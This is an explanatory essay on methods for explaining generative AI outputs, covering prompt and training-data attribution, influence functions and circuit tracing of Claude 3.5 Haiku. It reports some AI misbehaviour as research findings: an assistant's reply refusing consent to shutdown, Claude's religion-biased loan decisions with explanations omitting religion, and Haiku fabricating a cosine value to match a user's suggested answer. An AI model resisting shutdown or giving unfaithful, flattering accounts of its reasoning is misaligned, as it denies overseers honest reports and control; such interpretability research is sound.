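# Explaining Generative AI Models: What Researchers, Users and Affected People Can Learn from an Explanation

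## What counts as explaining a generative model

A generative model is a computer system that produces new text, images or other content, whereas older systems mostly picked an answer from a fixed list of labels. ChatGPT, Claude and image generators such as Stable Diffusion are all generative models. Engineers choose a model's design and training procedure, but they do not write the rules by which it arrives at a particular sentence or picture. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output resembles the training examples. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect its parameters, but inspecting them does not reveal why a letter it wrote opens with an apology. Research on explaining generative models tries to provide such explanations, for audiences ranging from the engineers who build the models to people who have never used one.

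### From a prompt to the next word

A language model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and another operation then transforms each vector separately. The numbers the layers compute between input and output are the model's activations. Researchers call a direction or component in the activations a feature if it stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a digit.

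After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over "are", "regret", "have" and many other tokens after "Dear applicant, we". The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. A one-page letter takes several hundred draws.

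Most image generators instead use a diffusion model, which learns in training to remove random noise that engineers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text prompt.

### Why open-ended output is harder to explain

Many explanation methods were developed for classifiers. A bank's classifier might take a fixed set of fields, such as income and debt, and return the probability that a borrower will default. A threshold then turns that probability into a yes or a no. An analyst can change one field, keep the others fixed and see how the probability changes. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, build on this idea and score each input by its effect on the output.

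Generated text offers no such number. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, a survey of the field, points out that a classifier's label is a single decision, while a generated text contains a multitude of them: which facts to include, in what tone, in what order. Somebody has to choose which of these to explain. When Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, adapted LIME and SHAP to summaries and answers, they first had to convert text into a number. One of their conversions takes the original output, with tokens y₁ to y_ℓ, and averages the log probability that the model assigns to each token, given a prompt x and the tokens before it:

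S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

If an analyst deletes a sentence from the prompt and the score S falls sharply, the output depended on that sentence. Other ways of turning the output into a number compare the new output with the old one for similarity of meaning. The resulting explanations agree more for some models and tasks than for others, so the choice of number is part of the explanation.

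The random draw causes a separate difficulty. The same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and a request for more documents on the next, so an explanation of a single letter may account for little more than luck. *Thought Branches* (2025) makes this case for the chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before an answer. Its method regenerates the text repeatedly from chosen points and studies the spread of results. Randomness also makes the question "what if the prompt had been different?" hard to interpret. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that runs on a Tuesday and uses the time of execution as its seed, the starting number from which software computes its random draws. Taken literally, the question of what the model would most likely have written from another prompt has an answer that would change if the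 model had run on Wednesday. The paper instead treats the draws as truly random, which makes the question one about probabilities.

Finally, the input is free text, with no fields to vary one at a time. Deleting a fact also changes the prompt's length, grammar and tone. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that spacing, capitals or a missing comma can alter a model's output. It also describes models that still predict a passage's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expressed any. The output can therefore change even if the deleted fact didn't matter, and if it stays the same, the model may never have relied on the passage at all.

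### Faithful and merely plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what produced the output, and plausible to the extent that a reader finds it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a faithful account of a bad decision may sound absurd.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, give an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications in which the finances were identical but the applicants' stated religions differed. In one pair, the model rejected one application, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would seem like sensible underwriting, but neither mentions religion.

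A single reversal could be random, but across 2,500 applications the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap far too consistent to be chance. Where the decision flipped, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses, so nobody could have found the pattern by reading the explanations one at a time. The effect is small, and because a language model wrote the variations, they may also differ in other wording.

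How plausible an explanation seems also depends on who reads it. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a flawed medical explanation full of technical terms, which may impress a patient while a doctor spots the flaw. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that demand for user-friendly products was pushing developers towards explanations that are more convincing but possibly less accurate.

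### Looking inside: probes and interventions

One way round a model's own account is to examine its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from them:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at some layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the result into a probability p between 0 and 1. To build a probe for whether a text concerns a woman, for example, a researcher runs many labelled texts through the model, records h for each, and fits w and b so that p is near 1 for the texts about women and near 0 for the rest. The model's own parameters stay fixed. If the probe then succeeds on new texts, the activations contain this information in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

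Probing can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this limitation the causal gap. For example, a model may register an applicant's sex and write the same letter regardless. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers use an intervention, in which they change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They might push h along the direction w, or overwrite it with the activation from a different prompt, and compare the probabilities of the next tokens before and after. A shift in the predicted direction is evidence that the model uses the information, while the absence of a shift is weaker evidence that it does not, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

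### The main approaches

Attribution assigns each part of the prompt, or each training document, a share of responsibility for an output. Mechanistic interpretability explains behaviour through the computations inside the model, often after decomposing its activations into sparse features. Newer research translates activations into text. Schneider discusses an early version in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what activated individual neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Self-explanation is the model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. It is the easiest kind to obtain and read, but Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt its faithfulness because the model generates the account by the same process as the answer and has no special access to that process.

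Surveys classify explanations differently. Schneider has four groups: feature attribution, sample-based methods (which include tracing outputs to training examples), probing and mechanistic interpretability. He admits that the groups are not conceptually clean, since "attribution" describes what an explanation looks like and "mechanistic" describes what the researcher investigates. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) has a separate category for explanations in natural language. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, use only two categories: explanations of particular outputs and explanations of inner workings.

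Access to the model matters more than these labels to anyone who wants to use a method. Most methods in Schneider's survey need the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not share with outsiders. Someone with only a chat window can ask the model for a self-explanation, or try a coarse form of attribution by editing the prompt and seeing how the output changes.

*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review of 18 earlier reviews and 45 empirical studies, sorts techniques by origin instead. Most of the studies modified a technique from the era of classifiers, others used one unchanged, and few developed a new one. Thirteen of the 45 left at least one technique unevaluated. The review excluded preprints and searched for the phrase "explainable AI" and its variants, so it probably undercounts mechanistic research, much of which appears in preprints and under other names.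 Its finding that researchers rely on older techniques applies best to applied fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity, where many of its studies come from.

### One letter, three readers

Suppose a council officer pastes an application for a hardship grant into a language model, asks whether the applicant qualifies, and requests a letter if she does not. The model drafts a polite letter refusing the grant because she has not documented her income. The officer signs and posts it.

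A researcher would want to know what in the computation produced that ground. They would ask whether activations that encode the applicant's surname played a part, and whether the letter changes when an intervention removes those activations. The researcher is interested in this letter mainly as one example among thousands.

The officer is a lay user, someone without technical training who uses a model's output. To decide whether to sign, the officer needs to know whether the ground is true and where in the file to check it. A diagram of features would be useless for this, but a pointer to the page where the bank statements should be would help a great deal.

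The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with a model's help. *Explainable Generative AI* distinguishes the needs of developers, regulators and end users, but she belongs to none of these groups. She has never seen the prompt and cannot run it again. She wants to know which facts and which rule the refusal was based on, and who is responsible for it. An explanation of the model might not be what she needs. If the officer had already decided to refuse and used the model only to write the letter, even a perfectly faithful account of the model's computation would explain the letter's wording but not the refusal.

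The explanation she needs also depends on what she wants to do. She might contest the decision, which means challenging it as wrong and seeking to have it reversed, for example because the model or the officer missed bank statements that were in the file. Or she might seek recourse, which means accepting the decision as correct and learning what to change to get a different one, such as including three months of statements when she applies again. Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change to the input that would have altered the outcome, so they suit recourse well when she can make that change. If the smallest change were a different nationality, the explanation would offer her no recourse, but it might be her best evidence for contesting the refusal.

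### A field without an agreed definition

With such different readers, researchers unsurprisingly disagree on what an explanation is. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on user studies and notes that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should have settled what an explanation is for, and how to tell a good one from a bad one, before building methods.

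Researchers used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a study with users. 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but the available tests measure different things, and a method can pass one and fail another. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

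Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, 26 found the tools moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues are wary of this enthusiasm because an earlier study had found practitioners keen on explanations they misunderstood.

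Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could do very well ahead of its theory because predictions got measurably better, so people could tell which methods worked. Explanation, they say, has no equivalent measure. This is a strong reply to anyone who cites deep learning's success to defend explanation methods that promise to help somebody, and those methods are its main target. They largely exempt research on model internals whose purpose is scientific understanding, which covers a good part of mechanistic interpretability.

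They propose to fix this by first naming the person and the task, then measuring whether the explanation improves performance on that task, rather than whether people like it or believe it. They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, but say that a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need it. The council officer could manage with a pointer to the right page of the file, even if it didn't show how the model produced its output, but an applicant who suspects that her surname counted against her would need to know what the model actually did.

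## Tracing an output to its prompt and training data

A pointer to the right page of a file is a simple form of attribution, because it identifies the part of the prompt behind an output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a model to write a statement from sources that support the statement. These are usually the same, but they differ when a model misreads something. Suppose the grant applicant's file contains a caseworker's note reading "income evidence not yet reviewed", and the model turns this into "You have not documented your income." No page supports that sentence, but an officer who looks for its cause will find the note and see that the model misread it.

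### Removing passages from the prompt

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed at MIT, finds which parts of the documents in a prompt caused a model to write a particular statement. The software splits the documents into sources, usually sentences, deletes a random subset of them, and computes the probability that the model would write the same statement from what remains. It repeats this with other subsets and looks for a pattern in the results. Random token sampling doesn't affect these probabilities, because the software scores the original statement instead of generating a new one.

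Let v be a list of ones and zeros recording which sources remain, and f(v) the resulting probability. Because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, ContextCite works with its log odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), which can take any value. It approximates them with a linear formula:

log odds of f(v) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

A surrogate model is a simple formula that stands in for a complicated model. Each weight wᵢ is the attribution for source i, and b estimates the log odds with every source removed.

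An example prompt contains three passages: the scheme's rule that applicants must supply bank statements, the caseworker's note, and a tenancy agreement. The table gives invented probabilities for the sentence "You have not documented your income."

| Passages left in the prompt | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, note and tenancy agreement | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Note and tenancy agreement | 0.73 | 1.0 |
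| Rule and tenancy agreement | 0.12 | −2.0 |
| Tenancy agreement only | 0.02 | −3.9 |

If deleting the tenancy agreement as well changes none of these numbers, the formula that fits them is −3.9 + 1.9v₁ + 4.9v₂ + 0v₃. With a weight of 4.9, including the note multiplies the odds of the sentence by e⁴·⁹, or about 130. Including the rule multiplies them by about 7, and including the tenancy agreement has no effect, so the officer should read the note first.

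Three passages have only eight subsets, so a computer can try them all, but a long prompt has far too many. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica using a 98-sentence article, and ContextCite fits its formula after 32 random deletions. So few are enough because most statements depend on a handful of sentences. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both had roughly the sum of their separate effects. A linear formula would do worse if two sentences repeated the same fact, since deleting either alone would then change little.

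With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives on question answering and news summaries, including the model's attention weights and deleting one sentence at a time. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, although some of these test sets had only about twenty examples.

### When the model could have answered anyway

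The most direct test of such weights is whether they predict the effect of new deletions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports this test on three open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Across three datasets, the rank correlation between ContextCite's predictions and the actual effects was between 0.77 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect ordering. ContextCite therefore measures the effect of deletion well, but Trinh and colleagues point out that this kind of test favours methods based on deletion.

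Their own test concerns information that a model has already learned. They trained the models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them prompts in which half the passages came from those documents. ContextCite's ranking of the passages changed considerably. Its agreement with the ranking from before the extra training was only 0.39 to 0.56, out of a maximum of 1. The grant example shows why. If the model would write the sentence with probability 0.90 without the note and 0.95 with it, the note's weight drops from 4.9 to about 0.75, although its text is the same.

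Trinh and colleagues regard this as unfaithful. That seems too harsh, since ContextCite is designed to measure what a passage contributed, and a passage contributes less when the model doesn't need it. But their result shows that a low score could mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model learned its content in training. Trinh and colleagues adapted ContextCite and three similar methods to tell these cases apart, and the best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

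Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, approached the same problem by editing facts instead of deleting them. They took questions that a model had answered with citations to retrieved passages, and replaced a value, such as a year, with a false one everywhere in those passages. If the model then gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original value, which no longer appeared in the prompt, it had answered from memory, meaning from its parameters.

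Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still included a citation. The share also varied with the edit. For one model, it was 4.6% when the edit moved the year by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved the year by more than a century. All six models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, but within one family the larger models generally answered from memory more often.

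On one of these models, ContextCite could not distinguish answers based on the passages from answers based on memory, scoring 0.507 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 35 answers in that comparison came from memory, so the result is imprecise, but it rules out a strong signal. Abbas and colleagues think ContextCite failed because deleting a passage removes support for every possible year at once, whereas editing it forces the model to choose. Their best alternative compared the model's probabilities at the disputed value with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, but more than half of its warnings would have been false alarms.

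### Which word changed the picture

The surrogate idea also works for images, provided that someone supplies a number to replace the probability of a sentence. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, applies it to programs that edit a photograph according to a written instruction. SMILE is an extension of LIME. It drops words from an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", runs the editor on each shortened version, and measures how far the result differs from the original edit. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution of numbers into another. SMILE then chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

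Σⱼ ωⱼ (Δⱼ − θ₀ − Σᵢ θᵢzⱼᵢ)²

Here Δⱼ is the change in the picture for version j, and zⱼᵢ is 1 if that version keeps word i and 0 if not. The factor ωⱼ gives more weight to versions whose meaning is close to the full instruction. A word with a large coefficient, positive or negative, makes a large difference to the picture, and SMILE shows it in a darker colour.

Dehghani tested the method on two editors, InstructPix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo. With InstructPix2Pix, shortened instructions produced snowy scenes when they kept "snowing" but not when they dropped it, which confirms that the word matters. Dehghani also checked whether the weights stayed similar after slight rewording and over repeated runs, how well the surrogate predicted the editor's behaviour, and whether the highlighted words matched a reference answer. She concludes that the attributions are robust and agree with human judgement.

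However, agreement with human judgement tests plausibility. The surrogate's predictions are better evidence of faithfulness, but only for instructions with words missing, many of which are ungrammatical. In Dehghani's examples, different grammatical forms of "snow" led to noticeably different pictures, so a word's coefficient can reflect its grammar as well as its meaning.

### Finding the same words in the training data

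Deleting a training document to see how the output changes requires training the model again, whereas deleting part of a prompt takes a fraction of a second. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, built a system that searches for matching text instead. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system highlights parts of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

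The training data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, so the software cannot read through it for each response. Engineers prepare an index in advance. For every position in the data, they take the text from there onwards, then sort all these texts in dictionary order. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the response, the software looks up where the response from that word onwards would fall in the sorted list. At least one of its two neighbours there shares the longest possible opening with it, so the software needs to compare it only with those two. Each step of the lookup halves the remaining list, so about 40 steps are enough. The software does this for every starting position at the same time.

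To avoid cluttering the screen, OLMoTrace keeps only one match for every 20 tokens of the response. It multiplies the frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

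In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace finds these words in the training data, and the user can open a document and often follow a link to the original web page. This helps the user check the claim, but it does not show that the page caused the model to make it. OLMoTrace searches the training data for text from the response and does not use the model's parameters, so it would find the same pages if a person had typed the sentence. The model may have learned the date from thousands of other pages, including many that word it differently, and might have written the same sentence without this one. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it.

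Word-for-word search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source first was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share.

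The matches may also fall mostly outside the decision that a reader wants explained. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by an OLMo model and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and about 1% in the decision. Some of this gap is unsurprising because a decision takes few words, but a reader would still learn little from the matches about why the model reached its verdict.

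### Estimating the effect of a training document

Influence functions address the causal question that OLMoTrace leaves open. They estimate how an output would change if a training document had counted for slightly more, without retraining the model. If f is some measure of the output, such as the log probability of an answer, the influence of document z on it is

I(z) = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

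θ\* stands for the model's trained parameters, and L(z, θ\*) for its loss on the document, which is large when the model predicts the text badly. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ\*) lists how the loss on the document responds to a small change in each parameter. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which extra training on the document would push the parameters.
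- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around θ\*. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push into a movement. The parameters move little in directions where the rest of the data hold them firmly, and further where they do not.
- ∇f(θ\*) lists how the output measure responds to each parameter, and so converts the movement into a change in the output.

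A positive result means that giving the document more weight would raise f. Dividing the result by N estimates the effect of adding one more copy of the document to a training set of N documents.

A model with a single parameter, θ, can be used to test the approximation. Let the training data be the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and the loss on each number x be ½(θ − x)². Training then sets θ to the average, 4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss for the number 6 is 4 − 6 = −2. If f is simply θ, the influence of the 6 is 2, and the formula predicts that adding a second 6 will raise θ by 2/3, or about 0.67. Retraining on 2, 4, 6 and 6 actually raises θ to 4.5, an increase of 0.5. The formula gets the direction right but overstates the size of the change, and this error shrinks as the training set grows.

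Influence functions are harder to apply to language models. The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique best setting of the parameters, but developers usually stop earlier, and many settings may do equally well. The Hessian is also very large, with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated it one layer at a time for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but had enough computing power to search only a fraction of the training data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied an approximation that needs less computation to an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of training text. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of both the model and the data, and OLMoTrace's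 index covers almost thirty times as much text.

Influence functions can find connections that a search for matching words would miss. Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its subject. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer faces separation from its crew.

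### How far to trust an influence score

That connection is only plausible, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had found influence functions a poor guide to what happens when researchers retrain a network. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave further reason for doubt in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmless examples and a few harmful ones, then used influence functions to trace harmful replies back to harmful examples. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 21%, depending on the model and the version of the method. The simpler method of comparing the models' activations was at least 96% accurate. The test assumes that the harmful examples caused the harmful replies, which is likely, but Li and colleagues did not check this example by example.

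Two studies from late 2026 did retrain models, though much smaller ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models of GPT-2's design with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For each item that only the full model learned, they checked how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by influence functions came from the removed set. In the models trained on the most text, the share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but was at most 35% for facts. It was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time. The share for reflexives was higher in models trained on less text.

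The low figure for facts may not be a failure, because a sentence that mentions only part of a fact may well help a model learn it. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than after deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also fell further than after deleting the sentences with the most similar vocabulary.

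This is good evidence that influence functions can identify text that matters even when it doesn't look relevant. But 60,000 sentences were about 2.5% of the models' training data, so the experiment supports claims about large groups of sentences, not single ones. The models also had only about 67 million parameters, and the evidence for larger models is weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. They warn that paying or blaming authors based on influence scores could be unfair.

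### What a lay user can check

ContextCite's output is easy to use. An officer who sees the caseworker's note highlighted can open it and notice that the model misread it. But running ContextCite requires the probability of a given answer, which an ordinary chat window does not show. The officer can still use the editing test from Abbas and colleagues by changing a date or an amount in the pasted document, asking again in a new chat, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the old figure comes back, the model did not take it from the document. Answers vary from run to run, so the officer should repeat the test several times. Similarly, someone editing a photograph can remove "snowing" from the instruction and look at the result, without needing SMILE's coefficients.

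Anyone who uses an OLMo model on the Allen Institute's website can use OLMoTrace. A user can see whether a phrase that sounds original already existed, and can read the page around a matching claim to judge whether it is reliable. A match doesn't show that the claim is true, because OLMoTrace matches false sentences as well as true ones. For the grant letter, OLMoTrace might show where a stock refusal phrase appears in the training data, but the officer could not use it to find out whether the applicant had sent her bank statements.

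Lay users cannot check the results of influence functions on their own, because doing so requires the model's parameters, its training data and a great deal of computing. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of GPU time for their small models alone.

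## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Attribution to a prompt or to training data identifies text that influenced an output, but not what the model did with that text, which mechanistic interpretability tries to describe. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers on how Claude 3.5 Haiku works, a small commercial model it had released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for diagramming the steps behind a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to tasks from rhyming to medical diagnosis. One of the papers' examples is the sum 36 + 59. Addition suits the method because most people know the right answer and a standard procedure for reaching it, and because researchers can run the model on all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below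 100.

### Replacing neurons with features

Each layer has a part called an MLP, which transforms every token's vector separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model by labelling its neurons one by one. A common theory, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

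A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small additional network that converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + d

E is the encoder and D the decoder, b and d are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

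‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model gets from one point to the next. A transcoder has the same parts, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates the MLP of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues built a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

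a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here x_ℓ is the vector that layer ℓ reads, a_ℓ lists the activities of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of its MLP. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Dᵢ contains all the decoder weights of feature i, and c is a constant. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features. Without the factor ‖Dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activities and enlarging the decoder weights to match. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

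### Drawing and pruning the graph

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. To study one prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the two at every layer and token. These corrections are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them. The researchers also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the vectors' rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The adjusted model gives exactly the original's output, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features.

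An attribution graph displays those contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its input, before the threshold applies.

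Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It rescales the edges arriving at each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and stores them in a matrix N. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If one feature supplies 60% of the input to a second, and the second supplies 50% of the input to the output, that path counts for 0.3. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

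B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The software keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes, and the resulting graph scored 0.70 on a measure of how much of the computation it accounted for. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and raised the score to 0.87. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

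Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers intervene in Haiku itself. They typically set a group of features to the negative of their usual values and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Two routes to 95

The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" splits into parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit.

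| Step | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the two | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Further features combine the two results into 95, the most likely answer for a number near 92 that ends in 5. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision. There is no separate step for carrying, because the rough estimate is already in the nineties and so includes the extra ten.

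The middle row of the table works like a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the model needs an intermediate step like this because a feature that took its input directly from the two numbers couldn't respond only to sums of 5. Its input would be the sum of a contribution from each number. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs in those two cases would add up to the same positive total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of the latter inputs would then have to be positive, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

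The interventions largely supported this. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers. These tests also provide little evidence about carrying, because 6 + 9, 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 all exceed ten, so the tens digit should be 9 in every case.

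Prompts that don't ask for arithmetic provide better evidence that the features matter. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in academic citations. One was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume dates from 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

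The general picture also agrees with earlier research by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the neurons of other models and described those models' addition as a "bag of heuristics".

### Haiku's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and then asked how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers' graph for the "95" in this conversation showed the same set of features as in the shorter prompt. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them by a different process.

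Part of Haiku's account fits the graph, since the model appears to look up 6 plus 9, but the graph doesn't show carrying or a separate addition of the tens. The account is therefore plausible but, on this evidence, only partly faithful. This hardly matters to someone checking the answer, because the steps Haiku listed prove that 36 + 59 is 95. It matters more to someone predicting when the model will fail, because column addition works for numbers of any length, whereas an estimate combined with a memorised last digit might not.

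The mismatch shows that a model can give a correct answer and a fluent, valid explanation that doesn't describe how it reached the answer. Finding out how often this happens would take systematic tests rather than a single sum. In Lindsey and colleagues' own examples, the steps Haiku wrote sometimes matched its computation and sometimes didn't. When it wrote out the square root of 64 as a step in a longer problem, the graph showed it doing that calculation. When a user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4, the graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

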